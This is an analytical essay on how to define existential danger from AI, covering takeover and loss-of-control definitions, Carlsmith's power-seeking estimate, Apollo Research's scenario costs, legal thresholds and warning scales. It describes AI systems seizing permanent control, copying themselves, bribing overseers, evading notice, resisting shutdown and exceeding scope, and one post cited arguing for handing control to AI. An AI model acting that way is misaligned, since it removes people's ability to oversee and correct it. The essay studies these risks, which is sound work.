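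The method of checking each AGI against a stored original, which MacAskill described three years after Hanson's review, partly answers this. A stored copy doesn't change, so it could notice when its successors had, but the world would change around it. If James Madison were brought back today, he could explain what he meant by freedom of speech and still not know whether it covers a computer program. Either the original would have to learn about the new world, which might cause its values to drift, or it would eventually be checking laws it didn't understand. Nobody has shown that the method would work for a century, let alone forever. Karnofsky, who has argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, concedes in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his main discussion of this was "pretty hand-wavy".

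Rival AIs might also appear. Hanson finds it easy to imagine a world of competing immortals, and people in such a world might regain some power by allying with one of them. Kokotajlo is doubtful, because European empires kept conquering other peoples even while they fought each other. He thinks AIs that don't share human goals would have a common interest in neutralising the people who want to restrain them. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, rivals could hold on to whatever they already had. That would protect people who still controlled a country, but make it much harder for people who had lost theirs to take it back.

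All these arguments are about whether the AI would stay in power, but people might not recover even if it lost power. Spain lost Mexico in 1821, three centuries after Cortés conquered it, but the Aztec state did not come back. Similarly, if one AI overthrew another, people might still be ruled by an AI. Hanson expects that even a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, but people would gain little if the aliens won. If an AI broke down after 300 years, it could leave behind people whose families had not run a power station for ten generations, and they might starve before they learned to do the work the AI had done.

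## When overpowering would and would not be a catastrophe

An AI could have the ability to take permanent control of the world and never use it. It could also take control and then govern well. An existential catastrophe is an event, so we can't infer that one will happen from the AI's ability alone. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post written for Convergence Analysis, calls the distinction between a risk and the catastrophe itself arguably obvious but often overlooked.

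### Four cases

Suppose an AI seizes the world's power stations, farms and armies, and nobody can ever dislodge it. It would be a bad ruler if it turned most of the farmland over to factories and left the few million survivors and all their descendants living in camps.

A good AI ruler would seize the same things against the same resistance, and would also keep them forever. But it would end war, cure most diseases and let people live more or less as they like.

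An obedient servant could do what either ruler did, but it never does. It runs the power stations as instructed and switches itself off whenever someone asks.

Finally, suppose a nuclear war kills everyone, and AI had nothing to do with it.

| Case | Is the AI an existential danger under the overpowering definition? | Does an existential catastrophe occur under the lost-potential definition? |
|---|---|---|
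| Bad ruler | Yes | Yes |
| Good ruler | Yes | Probably not, unless self-government is a large part of what makes a future good |
| Obedient servant | Yes | No, though there is a risk of one if the AI might change |
| Nuclear war | There is no AI to classify | Yes |

Bostrom and Ord use the lost-potential definition, on which a catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential. On this definition, the bad ruler and the war are catastrophes because of the potential they destroy, while the good ruler might be acceptable. Greaves goes further, arguing that the replacement of humans as the dominant species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the newcomers were intelligent and sentient. Even an AI without feelings that replaced humanity might not cause a catastrophe if it went on to create huge numbers of flourishing beings. It also matters whom the AI replaces,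 since a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control, as Bales remarks.

The obedient servant is the most awkward case for the overpowering definition. In ordinary speech, the ability to do harm isn't enough to make someone a danger. A bus driver could kill 40 passengers by steering off a bridge, but nobody calls the driver a danger to them. Passengers, though, have good evidence that bus drivers are safe, because there have been millions of safe journeys and drivers want to live too. People would have no comparable record for an AI that could defeat all of them, and they couldn't learn from the first failure. Calling the servant an existential danger is therefore reasonable as a precaution, but not as a prediction about what it will do.

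### At a kind master's mercy

Some philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) would say that the servant's power is already a loss for humanity, even if nothing ever goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard example from this tradition, in which a group of slaves has a generally well-meaning master who has the right to whip them for fun but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is just the absence of interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, which some people find deeply counterintuitive.

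In 1997, the philosopher Philip Pettit named the republican alternative "freedom as non-domination". On his account, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when it depends only on what the powerful person pleases, and nothing forces them to respect the other's interests as the other sees them. A master dominates his slaves because he can whip them whenever he likes, even if he never does.

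Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligence. He starts from AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark about computers taking control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow argues that "the pets of kind owners are still pets", in reply to the many people who worry about superintelligence and hope to make it friendly.

Sparrow thinks power is compatible with freedom only if people can resist it. A friendly AI that interfered only for people's good would therefore be like a benevolent dictator. The AI might consult people first and do what they decided, but a superintelligent AI could also ignore them. Governments, by contrast, have to persuade citizens, who can ultimately overthrow them. In his view, people would be unfree even with a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm them, because it still could if it wanted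 to. To preserve their freedom, it would have to be unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. Fixing its motives forever would also increase the danger that its idea of people's interests would differ from their own.

He adds that people would behave differently around such a machine. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people are free from domination if they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Dogs and cats work to please their owners, and people would have similar reasons to please the AI. They would also find it harder to make plans if they were worried about its reaction. Someone who rejects the republican account of freedom can still count these as harms, although they arise only if people know or suspect how powerful the AI is.

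Sparrow treats the power to overthrow a government as the ultimate check on it. People have no such power over an AI that meets the overpowering definition. But domination doesn't require a power that people can't overthrow. An employer who can sack people on a whim dominates them, even if a court could stop this next year. The republican argument therefore explains why the servant's unused power might be bad, but not why it is an existential matter, which depends on whether people could ever remove that power.

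On the rival view, unused power is bad only because it might be used. *Digital Domination* (2025) describes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's notion of negative liberty as the absence of restraints on action. Moen associates a similar view with Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, for whom people are free to do something as long as nobody prevents them. By this standard, the obedient servant has taken away no one's freedom. It could still be terrible to live with, because even a tiny chance each year of it turning on people would add up over the centuries.

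The two views differ most clearly if the chance of the AI turning on people is exactly zero. A believer in negative liberty would then see no loss, while Sparrow would see people as no freer than before. He admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, and it is hard to say what people would be missing, apart from the knowledge that they could say no. In practice nobody could be sure that the chance was zero, so on both views people should keep the ability to remove AI.

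Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligence is a real possibility has strong reason to halt research that might lead to it. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) uses an analogy to explain why it matters so much whether he is right. People board planes despite the small chance of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash.

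Luck thinks the argument proves too much. God, if there is one, could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should hope that God doesn't exist, however good God might be. Luck suggests avoiding this conclusion by denying that people should want as much freedom from domination as possible. In his example, a friendly AI helps people become so rich and decadent that they decide to destroy any alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. An AI that couldn't act against human interests would have to let them. Luck prefers a future in which the AI can act against those interests and stops them.

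People usually prevent atrocities by giving limited power to a group they can reform or disband, such as a police force. This wouldn't work in Luck's story, because the people planning the massacre would disband the police. The example shows that an unremovable guardian could sometimes be good if it is the right kind, but Luck isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be.

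### Carlsmith's chain of six claims

Anyone who sees an AI's power as a source of risk needs to know how likely that power is to lead to disaster. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits this question into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand reasonably well how having power over people would affect those plans.

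| Claim | Probability if the claims above it are true | Probability that it and all the claims above it are true |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
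| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until AI systems have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product of the steps' probabilities to 5%. He gave reasons for doubt at each step. Companies might get most of what they want from collections of specialised systems that don't plan, which would weaken the incentive to build systems that do. Testing might expose systems that seek power before anyone deploys them. People would probably see smaller failures before one that cost a trillion dollars, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, so they might react in time. He gave the next step only 40% because even a loss on that scale is very far from the end of human control.

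The ability to disempower humanity enters Carlsmith's chain at that step, which also requires that AI systems use their power and that people fail to stop them. AI systems might disempower a divided humanity that would have won if united, so they could satisfy this step without meeting the overpowering definition. The obedient servant meets the definition but doesn't satisfy an earlier step in the chain, because it never seeks power in unintended ways.

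He called the numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and entering low and high values for every step gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. He based the probability that such systems will be possible on his forecast of AI progress at the time, and he invited readers with different forecasts to substitute their own. Someone who is now certain that they will be possible by 2070, and keeps his other numbers, gets about 8%.

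Multiplying six probabilities can also mislead. People may be reluctant to call anything 99% likely, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the total. They may also forget how much the truth of one claim should raise their confidence in the next. To check this, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three claims, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He acknowledged that this wasn't much of a test, because he was used to thinking about the original six. The total also leaves out some ways that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe, since one could happen even if some of the claims were false.

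### From disempowerment to catastrophe

Carlsmith made it a separate claim that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, rather than treating this as true by definition. He gave the claim a 95% probability, but admitted that he hadn't thought about it very much. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also separates disempowerment from catastrophe in its version of his argument.

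The most obvious reason to deny that overpowering humanity would be a catastrophe is optimism about what the AI systems would do with the world. Perhaps all sufficiently intelligent beings come to want the same good things. Carlsmith doubts that they would want these things simply because they are right. An AI programmed to lose at chess would get better at losing as it became more intelligent, and it wouldn't discover that it ought to win or to reduce poverty. He finds it harder to assess the idea that intelligent systems might converge on cooperation because it benefits them. But a system much stronger than everyone else gains less from cooperating, and many intelligent humans have committed atrocities. The future might also be good because the AI systems themselves were conscious and happy.

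Someone who finds these possibilities as likely as not would replace Carlsmith's 95% with 50%, which lowers the total from 5.1% to 2.7%. That change is much smaller than his own uncertainty about the other steps, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding how hard to resist an AI that is about to win.

Carlsmith limits his claim to disempowerment that people didn't intend. He doesn't think humans have a deep right to rule over the AI systems they build, some of which may deserve moral concern and even political rights. Sharing power with them might be right. He wants people to make that choice once they understand what is at stake, rather than have it forced on them before then.

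### Giving up control on purpose

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post its author describes as very rough notes, argues for choosing to hand control to AI. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI, meaning one with the goals people wanted it to have, could be better in all these respects. According to the post, it matters whether decisions are good for people or are what people would have wanted, not who makes them. The post compares human government in a world with such AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and suggests that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

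If an aligned AI could prevent wars that human leaders would blunder into, keeping those leaders in charge would get people killed. But a permanent handover to AI would leave people in the position of children who never grow up and take over from their parents.

A bigger problem is that people might be wrong about the AI. Suppose they are 90% sure that it is aligned, and that a future is worth 60 points under human control, 100 under an aligned AI and 0 under a misaligned one. Handing over control permanently is then worth 90 points on average. Suppose people can instead hand over control on trial. If the AI is aligned, the trial reduces the value by 5 points because people waste effort on checking it. If the AI is misaligned, they notice in time and go back to human control. The trial is then worth 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5 points on average, which is more than the permanent handover.

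In this example, both kinds of handover beat refusing, which supports the post's main point. Keeping the ability to change course is worthwhile only when there is enough doubt, so the permanent handover does better above about 92% confidence. However, the numbers are invented, and people would need to be far more confident if a misaligned AI would produce outcomes much worse than nothing.

A trial is real only if people can end it against the AI's wishes. If the AI could overpower them, they would regain control only if it chose to return it, which a misaligned AI is least likely to do. People would therefore have to test the AI before it could overpower them, then rely on it to behave the same way afterwards. The post predicts that large numbers of AI systems will help solve alignment. Their help might provide much better evidence than people have now, but people would still need to know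 whether those systems were trustworthy.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar distinction in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. People often delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. They don't need to supervise every action or understand every machine to have meaningful influence. In their view, the existential concern arises when people permanently lose the ability to revise the arrangement, even if each act of delegation was sensible.

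A voluntary handover of control to an AI can later become a case of overpowering. The AI doesn't impose anything on the people who agreed to the handover, but if their grandchildren, who never agreed, want control back and can't get it, the AI is imposing its will on them. People can also choose badly without ever finding out. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* includes worlds in which people deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines incapable of feeling, because they don't realise the difference. That would be a catastrophe under the lost-potential definition even if everyone had voted for it.

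### Where value-based definitions are vague

The lost-potential definition seems better suited to these cases because it concerns what people would actually lose, but Greaves shows that its boundaries are unclear too. The version she comes closest to endorsing counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. This expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability and measured relative to immediate, painless extinction. She suggests 90% as the large fraction but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. An AI takeover that left humanity's future with 30% of its previous expected value would be an existential catastrophe by the 50% standard but not by the 90% standard.

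Defining existential catastrophe as a loss of potential instead of expected value doesn't help much. Potential might mean the best future that is still possible. Greaves considers a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and that people have about a 1% chance of ever overthrowing. The best future is still possible, so humanity has lost no potential, but Greaves thinks the takeover should count as an existential catastrophe. Even extinction might not count under this definition, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom. Alternatively, potential might mean how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible policy. But that definition excludes permanent dictatorships, which people fear because they don't expect humanity to follow that policy.

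Expected value also depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it. In another of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship has used AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably hopes to be free within their lifetimes. If they learn the truth, the expected value of the future falls sharply by their probabilities, and on one way of doing the calculation the discovery is itself an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks it is more natural to say that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over. She can get this result by considering only what the discovery would cause, not what it would be evidence of, but this complicates the definition.

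If an AI held power instead of the dictators, the secret would cause less trouble for the overpowering definition, because people who can't remove an AI are in the same position whether or not they know it. The 1% chance of escape is harder to deal with. If that is the best chance people could give themselves, the AI can secure permanent rule with 99% probability, so it meets the definition only if the threshold is 99% or lower. Someone has to choose that threshold, just as they have to choose between Greaves's 50% and 90%.

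The overpowering definition also excludes some horrors that a value-based definition could include. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, then dies, after which life returns to normal. The loss of value could be as great as from human extinction. She considers this case unrealistic and suggests that requiring permanence, as the overpowering definition already does, could exclude it. An AI that could do what the sadist did, but could not stop people from regaining control afterwards, would not be an existential danger under the overpowering definition. Anyone who cares mainly about suffering may think it should count as one.

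### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Sienicki and Sienicki list three outcomes rather than relying on a single measure of value. In human extinction, no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilisation, which need not resemble the present one. In permanent disempowerment, people lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and any realistic way of regaining it, even if they remain healthy and prosperous.

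An AI that can overpower humanity might cause any of these outcomes, whereas Critch and Krueger's unsurvivable AI causes extinction specifically. The bad ruler permanently disempowers people and probably causes a collapse as well. The nuclear war causes extinction without any AI, and the obedient servant causes none of the three outcomes. The good ruler is hard to classify. Sienicki and Sienicki treat disempowerment as existential only if it is extensive and permanent enough to curtail humanity's potential. They accept that this requires judgments about which kinds of influence matter, so their list helps locate the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

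The list makes it harder to exaggerate. Evidence that an AI could wreck the world economy is not evidence that it could destroy civilisation, and a collapse of civilisation could leave survivors in many parts of the world. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would happen to those survivors.

The outcomes can also overlap, so adding their probabilities may count some futures twice. For example, if extinction had a probability of 3%, irreversible collapse 4% and permanent disempowerment 5%, the chance of at least one of them could be from 5% to 12%. It would be 5% if extinction and collapse happened only in futures that also involved permanent disempowerment.

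Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that a low chance of recovery is not the same as an irreversible loss. If people overthrow the regime that had a 1% chance of being overthrown, they have not suffered permanent disempowerment. For Greaves, the takeover was still an existential catastrophe, because it destroyed most of what people could expect from the future. She would call their escape an existential eucatastrophe, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt's term for an event about as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. After the escape, historians would disagree about what to call the takeover, but people deciding beforehand whether to prevent it would not, because they couldn't know that they would be in the lucky 1%.

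## Telling existential danger from lesser harm

Most of the harm AI could do would fall well short of an existential catastrophe, and governments have to decide which kinds to prepare for first. Officials usually write about "loss of control" rather than about AI overpowering humanity, and that phrase can cover anything from a program buying something without permission to human extinction.

### Putting a price on disasters

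Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, is one systematic attempt to sort these events. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive people and evade safety tests. The team read 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies, looking for detailed explanations of how an AI could bring about some outcome. They found 40 scenarios that matched at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described an outcome concretely enough for the team to estimate its cost.

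They wanted to score each scenario on severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun). They used economic cost to measure both, because disasters that hurt more people or last longer usually cost more.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Class |
|---|---|---|
| An AI copies itself to other computers and steals billions of dollars | $3 billion | Bounded |
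| An email assistant slowly makes its users anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Bounded |
| AIs that manage electricity cause blackouts in the US and Europe | $2.3 trillion | Bounded |
| Military AIs draw the US and China into conflict | $5.5 trillion | Bounded |
| A security AI locks people out of American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
| An AI manipulates terrorists into releasing biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Bounded |
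| People shut down a network of AI-run companies that they can no longer steer | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
| An AI secretly prepares and releases a lethal virus | $120 trillion | Bounded |
| Humanity dies out (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | Strict |

The estimates are rough. For the email assistant, Stix and colleagues assumed anxiety disorders among American adults would rise by one percentage point, and added up the extra medical bills. For the lethal virus, they assumed it would kill 25–35% of the world's population and valued each life at $50,000. For extinction, they averaged an older estimate of $600 trillion with the world's total wealth, $487 trillion.

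Stix and colleagues separate their three classes with two thresholds. The lower one comes from the US Department of Homeland Security, which in 2011 treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. Events below that line are "Deviation" and are relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control falls between the two thresholds. It does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. The upper threshold is an existential catastrophe. Stix and colleagues found no agreed figure for this, so they drew the line for illustration only, on a scale that ends at $550 trillion. "Strict" loss of control lies above that line and is permanent and as severe as possible.

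The upper limit of the Bounded class is nearly 400,000 times its lower limit, so the class includes both a theft of $3 billion and a virus that kills more than two billion people. Apollo Research describes the classes as approximate in its summary, and Stix and colleagues expect researchers to divide the Bounded class further.

A more serious problem is that each scenario gets the same dollar figure for severity and persistence, so the second score adds no information. Stix and colleagues thought persistence was too hard to price separately and considered the two roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios. They may be, but the cases that matter most for the overpowering definition are those where severity and persistence differ, such as an AI that has done little damage so far but that nobody can remove.

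Persistence also differs from irreversibility, since harm that engineers quickly stopped could still be irreversible. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway, which leaves the fallen ones down.

None of the 12 scenarios costs less than $1.4 billion, so Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" doesn't refer to smaller events. This seems like weak evidence, because people who write detailed stories about future AI disasters have little reason to describe minor ones.

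### Where the overpowering definition draws the line instead

Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because they consider it too uncertain, but two of the four scenarios they treat as extinction come from papers about disempowerment. In one, Dung defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, and argues that extinction is its most likely form. In the other, Carlsmith calls extinction one salient route to disempowering people.

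The upper threshold comes partly from Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes an inescapable dystopia as well as extinction. But every scenario placed above it ends with everyone dead. An AI that kept eight billion people alive but powerless would be hard to place. If it also ran the economy well, its estimated cost might be zero.

The overpowering definition would count that AI as an existential danger. It would also rank some of the other scenarios differently than the table does by cost. The thieving AI comes last in the table, but in the original story it hacks other computers without its overseers noticing, uses the stolen money to bribe people into approving its work, and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it. An AI with those abilities might be much closer to overpowering humanity than the electricity-managing AIs, which cause about 750 times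 the cost but which governments eventually remove from the grid.

The Playbook's closest concept to the overpowering definition is the "state of vulnerability", which is outside its three classes. Stix and colleagues warn that society may reach this state, in which an AI has, or could acquire, enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The servant that could defeat everyone but always obeys would put society in this state. So would a weaker AI that could cause only a Bounded disaster, so the state of vulnerability is broader than the ability to overpower humanity.

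Stix and colleagues think that such a state of vulnerability would be precarious even if researchers learned to give AI systems the right goals, because machines also malfunction for other reasons. They advise avoiding or delaying it, for example by giving an AI only the access its task requires. An assistant that answers emails may not need permission to delete them, since it could archive them instead. This kind of precaution is useful against both existential danger and lesser harm, so people don't always have to decide which one they face before taking it.

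### What official definitions require

Under the overpowering definition, people must be unable to regain control. The official and semi-official definitions of loss of control are less demanding.

| Source | What loss of control means | Must control be impossible to regain? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | No, extreme cost is enough |
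| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | AI systems operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it | No, though any path must be unclear |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (US Senate, 2025) | An AI breaks its instructions or rules, exceeds its intended scope, pursues other goals, resists shutdown or is otherwise harmfully unpredictable | No |
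| Somani and colleagues | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results | No |
| Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) | An AI doesn't operate according to human objectives, or people can't effectively oversee it and intervene | No |

The same small incident can meet some definitions of loss of control and not others. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, once bought something after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. This was a loss-of-control scenario under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill because Operator had exceeded its intended scope. Read literally, the EU code covers it too, because the user couldn't reliably direct the program. It doesn't meet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition, since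 the user could regain control by closing the program.

Stix and colleagues argue that the EU code doesn't extend to cases like this. The code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", a category that requires a significant impact on the European market, and one unwanted purchase has no such impact. That seems the better reading. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is harder to read this narrowly. Its last clause mentions harm to humanity, but the earlier ones apparently don't depend on it, so an AI that wrote 300 words when told to write 200 might qualify.

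The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, written by an international panel of experts, described loss of control as AI systems being outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left unclear whether the term covers cases where people could regain control, but only with great difficulty and at great cost. The 2026 edition explicitly includes those cases. An AI that people could remove only by rebuilding every data centre on Earth would now count as loss of control, even though it couldn't overpower humanity if people were able and willing to rebuild them.

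*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) turns the two halves of the new wording into separate categories, because planning for a recovery makes sense only if recovery is possible. The second category, in which regaining control is impossible, is very close to the overpowering definition. The paper notes that this wouldn't always lead to extinction and could instead result in the complete marginalisation of humanity, an outcome that Stix and colleagues leave out.

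The Gladstone Action Plan, which Stix and colleagues quote in their review, also comes close to the overpowering definition. It describes an AI so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Like the definition, this wording covers everyone's efforts, but it doesn't explicitly rule out a later recovery.

Many definitions leave out whose control matters. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control by whether an AI's developers can still reliably predict or steer it. A developer might be unable to do this even though a government could still seize the company's computers and turn them off. A developer could also keep perfect control of an AI that everyone else was powerless to resist, leaving humanity under the company's control.

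The definitions also differ on whether the AI has to do anything. The Singapore Consensus covers both people passively giving up control and AI systems undermining it. Under the overpowering definition, a handover counts as an existential danger only if people couldn't take control back.

Legislators have good reasons to use weaker definitions. A law that applied only after people had permanently lost control would be useless, because no court could enforce it against the AI. Early incidents are also useful evidence, even when nobody is hurt. But definitions that work well for collecting reports can mislead people who use them to count existential dangers. An official who read that loss of control had happened a thousand times last year might conclude that humanity had survived a thousand existential threats, even if most of the incidents were unwanted purchases and deleted files.

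### Counting deaths and dollars

Other laws set thresholds for casualties and damage. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether an AI model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

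Neither law requires that people be unable to regain control. An incident in which 51 people died would legally be a catastrophe even if the company contained the AI within an hour. These thresholds suit their purpose because investigators can count deaths and add up repair bills, whereas nobody has a standard way to measure how hard an AI would be to remove.

The California law also requires developers to report certain incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. An AI that had quietly made itself impossible to remove but had hurt nobody would not trigger that clause. A separate clause about models that deceive their developers might apply, but only if someone had noticed the deception.

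### One system or all of them

A hospital that can't correct its scheduling software has lost control of one system, whereas a general loss of control would mean that people could no longer control advanced AI anywhere. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes its subject, the loss of control of a particular system that has AI as a component, from "general loss of control of frontier AI", meaning the most advanced AI.

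Barrett and colleagues take their method from safety engineering. It treats an organisation as a set of controllers that keep some process within safe limits, and control is lost when the process goes outside them. In their worked example, a national intelligence agency uses AI agents to monitor chats. If these agents began flagging innocent people and the agency's analysts couldn't correct them, the agency would have lost control of its monitoring, but other organisations would still control their own AI systems. Barrett and colleagues stress that this could happen even if every AI involved operated exactly as its developers trained it to.

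A local loss of control can still be extremely destructive. Barrett and colleagues mention nuclear command, power grids and financial systems as places where losing control of an AI could be catastrophic. If an AI in a nuclear command system misread a radar signal and started a war, it might kill billions of people. The survivors could then switch it off, and they would face no other AI they couldn't control. By contrast, a general loss of control could begin without any deaths.

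Whether a local failure spreads depends partly on the systems around it. Chin and colleagues distinguish failures that die down from failures that grow. If one bank's AI freezes everyone's accounts, customers can borrow money or use another bank until engineers fix the fault. If every bank uses the same AI, customers have no working bank to switch to, and shops, employers and tax offices soon fail as well. Chin and colleagues argue that people can recover from a loss of control only if they have other systems, at every level that matters, to absorb the failure and rebuild.

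This gives people a reason to keep alternatives even if they trust their AI. But ordinary backups work best against accidents, because an AI that wanted to overpower humanity would have a reason to disable the other banks first.

### The warning levels

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and observes that early writing on AI safety mainly treated a system as either under human control or not. The paper compares the Playbook's three classes with a six-step scale from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) modelled the scale on public warning systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels.

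The scale depends on seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and drift from safe behaviour.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | No warning signs in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1 (low) | Warning signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 (medium) | Several research findings of the same sign, or isolated incidents in ordinary use |
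| 3 (high) | Consistent patterns across several incidents, or two or more signs together |
| 4 (severe) | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 (emergency) | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

These descriptions are abbreviated, and some levels have alternative conditions. For example, an AI that has successfully pursued its own misaligned goals, with effects cascading across critical infrastructure, can also justify level 5.

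The levels are mostly based on what people have seen an AI do, which may differ from what it can do. Thousands of customer-service chatbots might deceive their users, hide the deception and cost them money. These incidents could justify level 4 even if every chatbot ran on computers that its owner could unplug, and the scale would still be useful in that case. But an AI able to overpower humanity could be at level 0 if it had behaved perfectly or hidden its behaviour well enough, and that rating would be dangerously reassuring.

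Even the most serious situations on the scale may not involve an AI that can overpower humanity. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mark a threshold above which people can't restore systems to a safe state "without destructive measures". This implies that destructive measures might still work. If people could end the emergency by demolishing a dozen data centres, the AI could not overpower humanity, although the emergency would still be serious for people whose hospitals depended on those data centres.

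Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say which level the world has reached. They warn that by level 4 the systems may already be widely used, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain it after they notice. Anyone using the scale to decide when to prepare would therefore need to start well before the top level.

### What wording does to estimates

Differences in definition also affect forecasts. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts used several versions of its question about disaster. Grace, Stewart and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One version asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Another asked how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control advanced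 AI, and the median answer was 10%.

Those answers are inconsistent if they represent a single set of beliefs. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Different researchers answered the two versions, which might explain part of the difference. But the second version also describes how the disaster would happen, and people often find an event more believable when they're told how it could come about.

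Both versions include permanent disempowerment, so a researcher who expected AI to rule over a healthy population forever could give a high number. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss why they disagreed. The study used a stricter definition, under which an existential catastrophe meant either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, starting before 2100, yearly world output stayed below $1 trillion or the population stayed below one million for at least a million years.

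This definition is numerical, so two forecasters can't easily mean different things by it. But it excludes most forms of rule by AI. World output was about $111 trillion in 2025. If an AI took permanent control and kept output anywhere near that level, with billions of people alive, that would not be an existential catastrophe under this definition, so a forecaster certain of a bloodless takeover could answer 0% without contradiction.

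At the end of the discussions, the median member of the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. When the question covered a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the medians were about 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

Many of the sceptics evidently doubted that AI would destroy civilisation this century but also didn't expect it to turn out well. However, the second question differed from the first in both its outcomes and its time span, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more. A sceptic might have expected extinction, but only after 300 years, or expected people to survive in misery.

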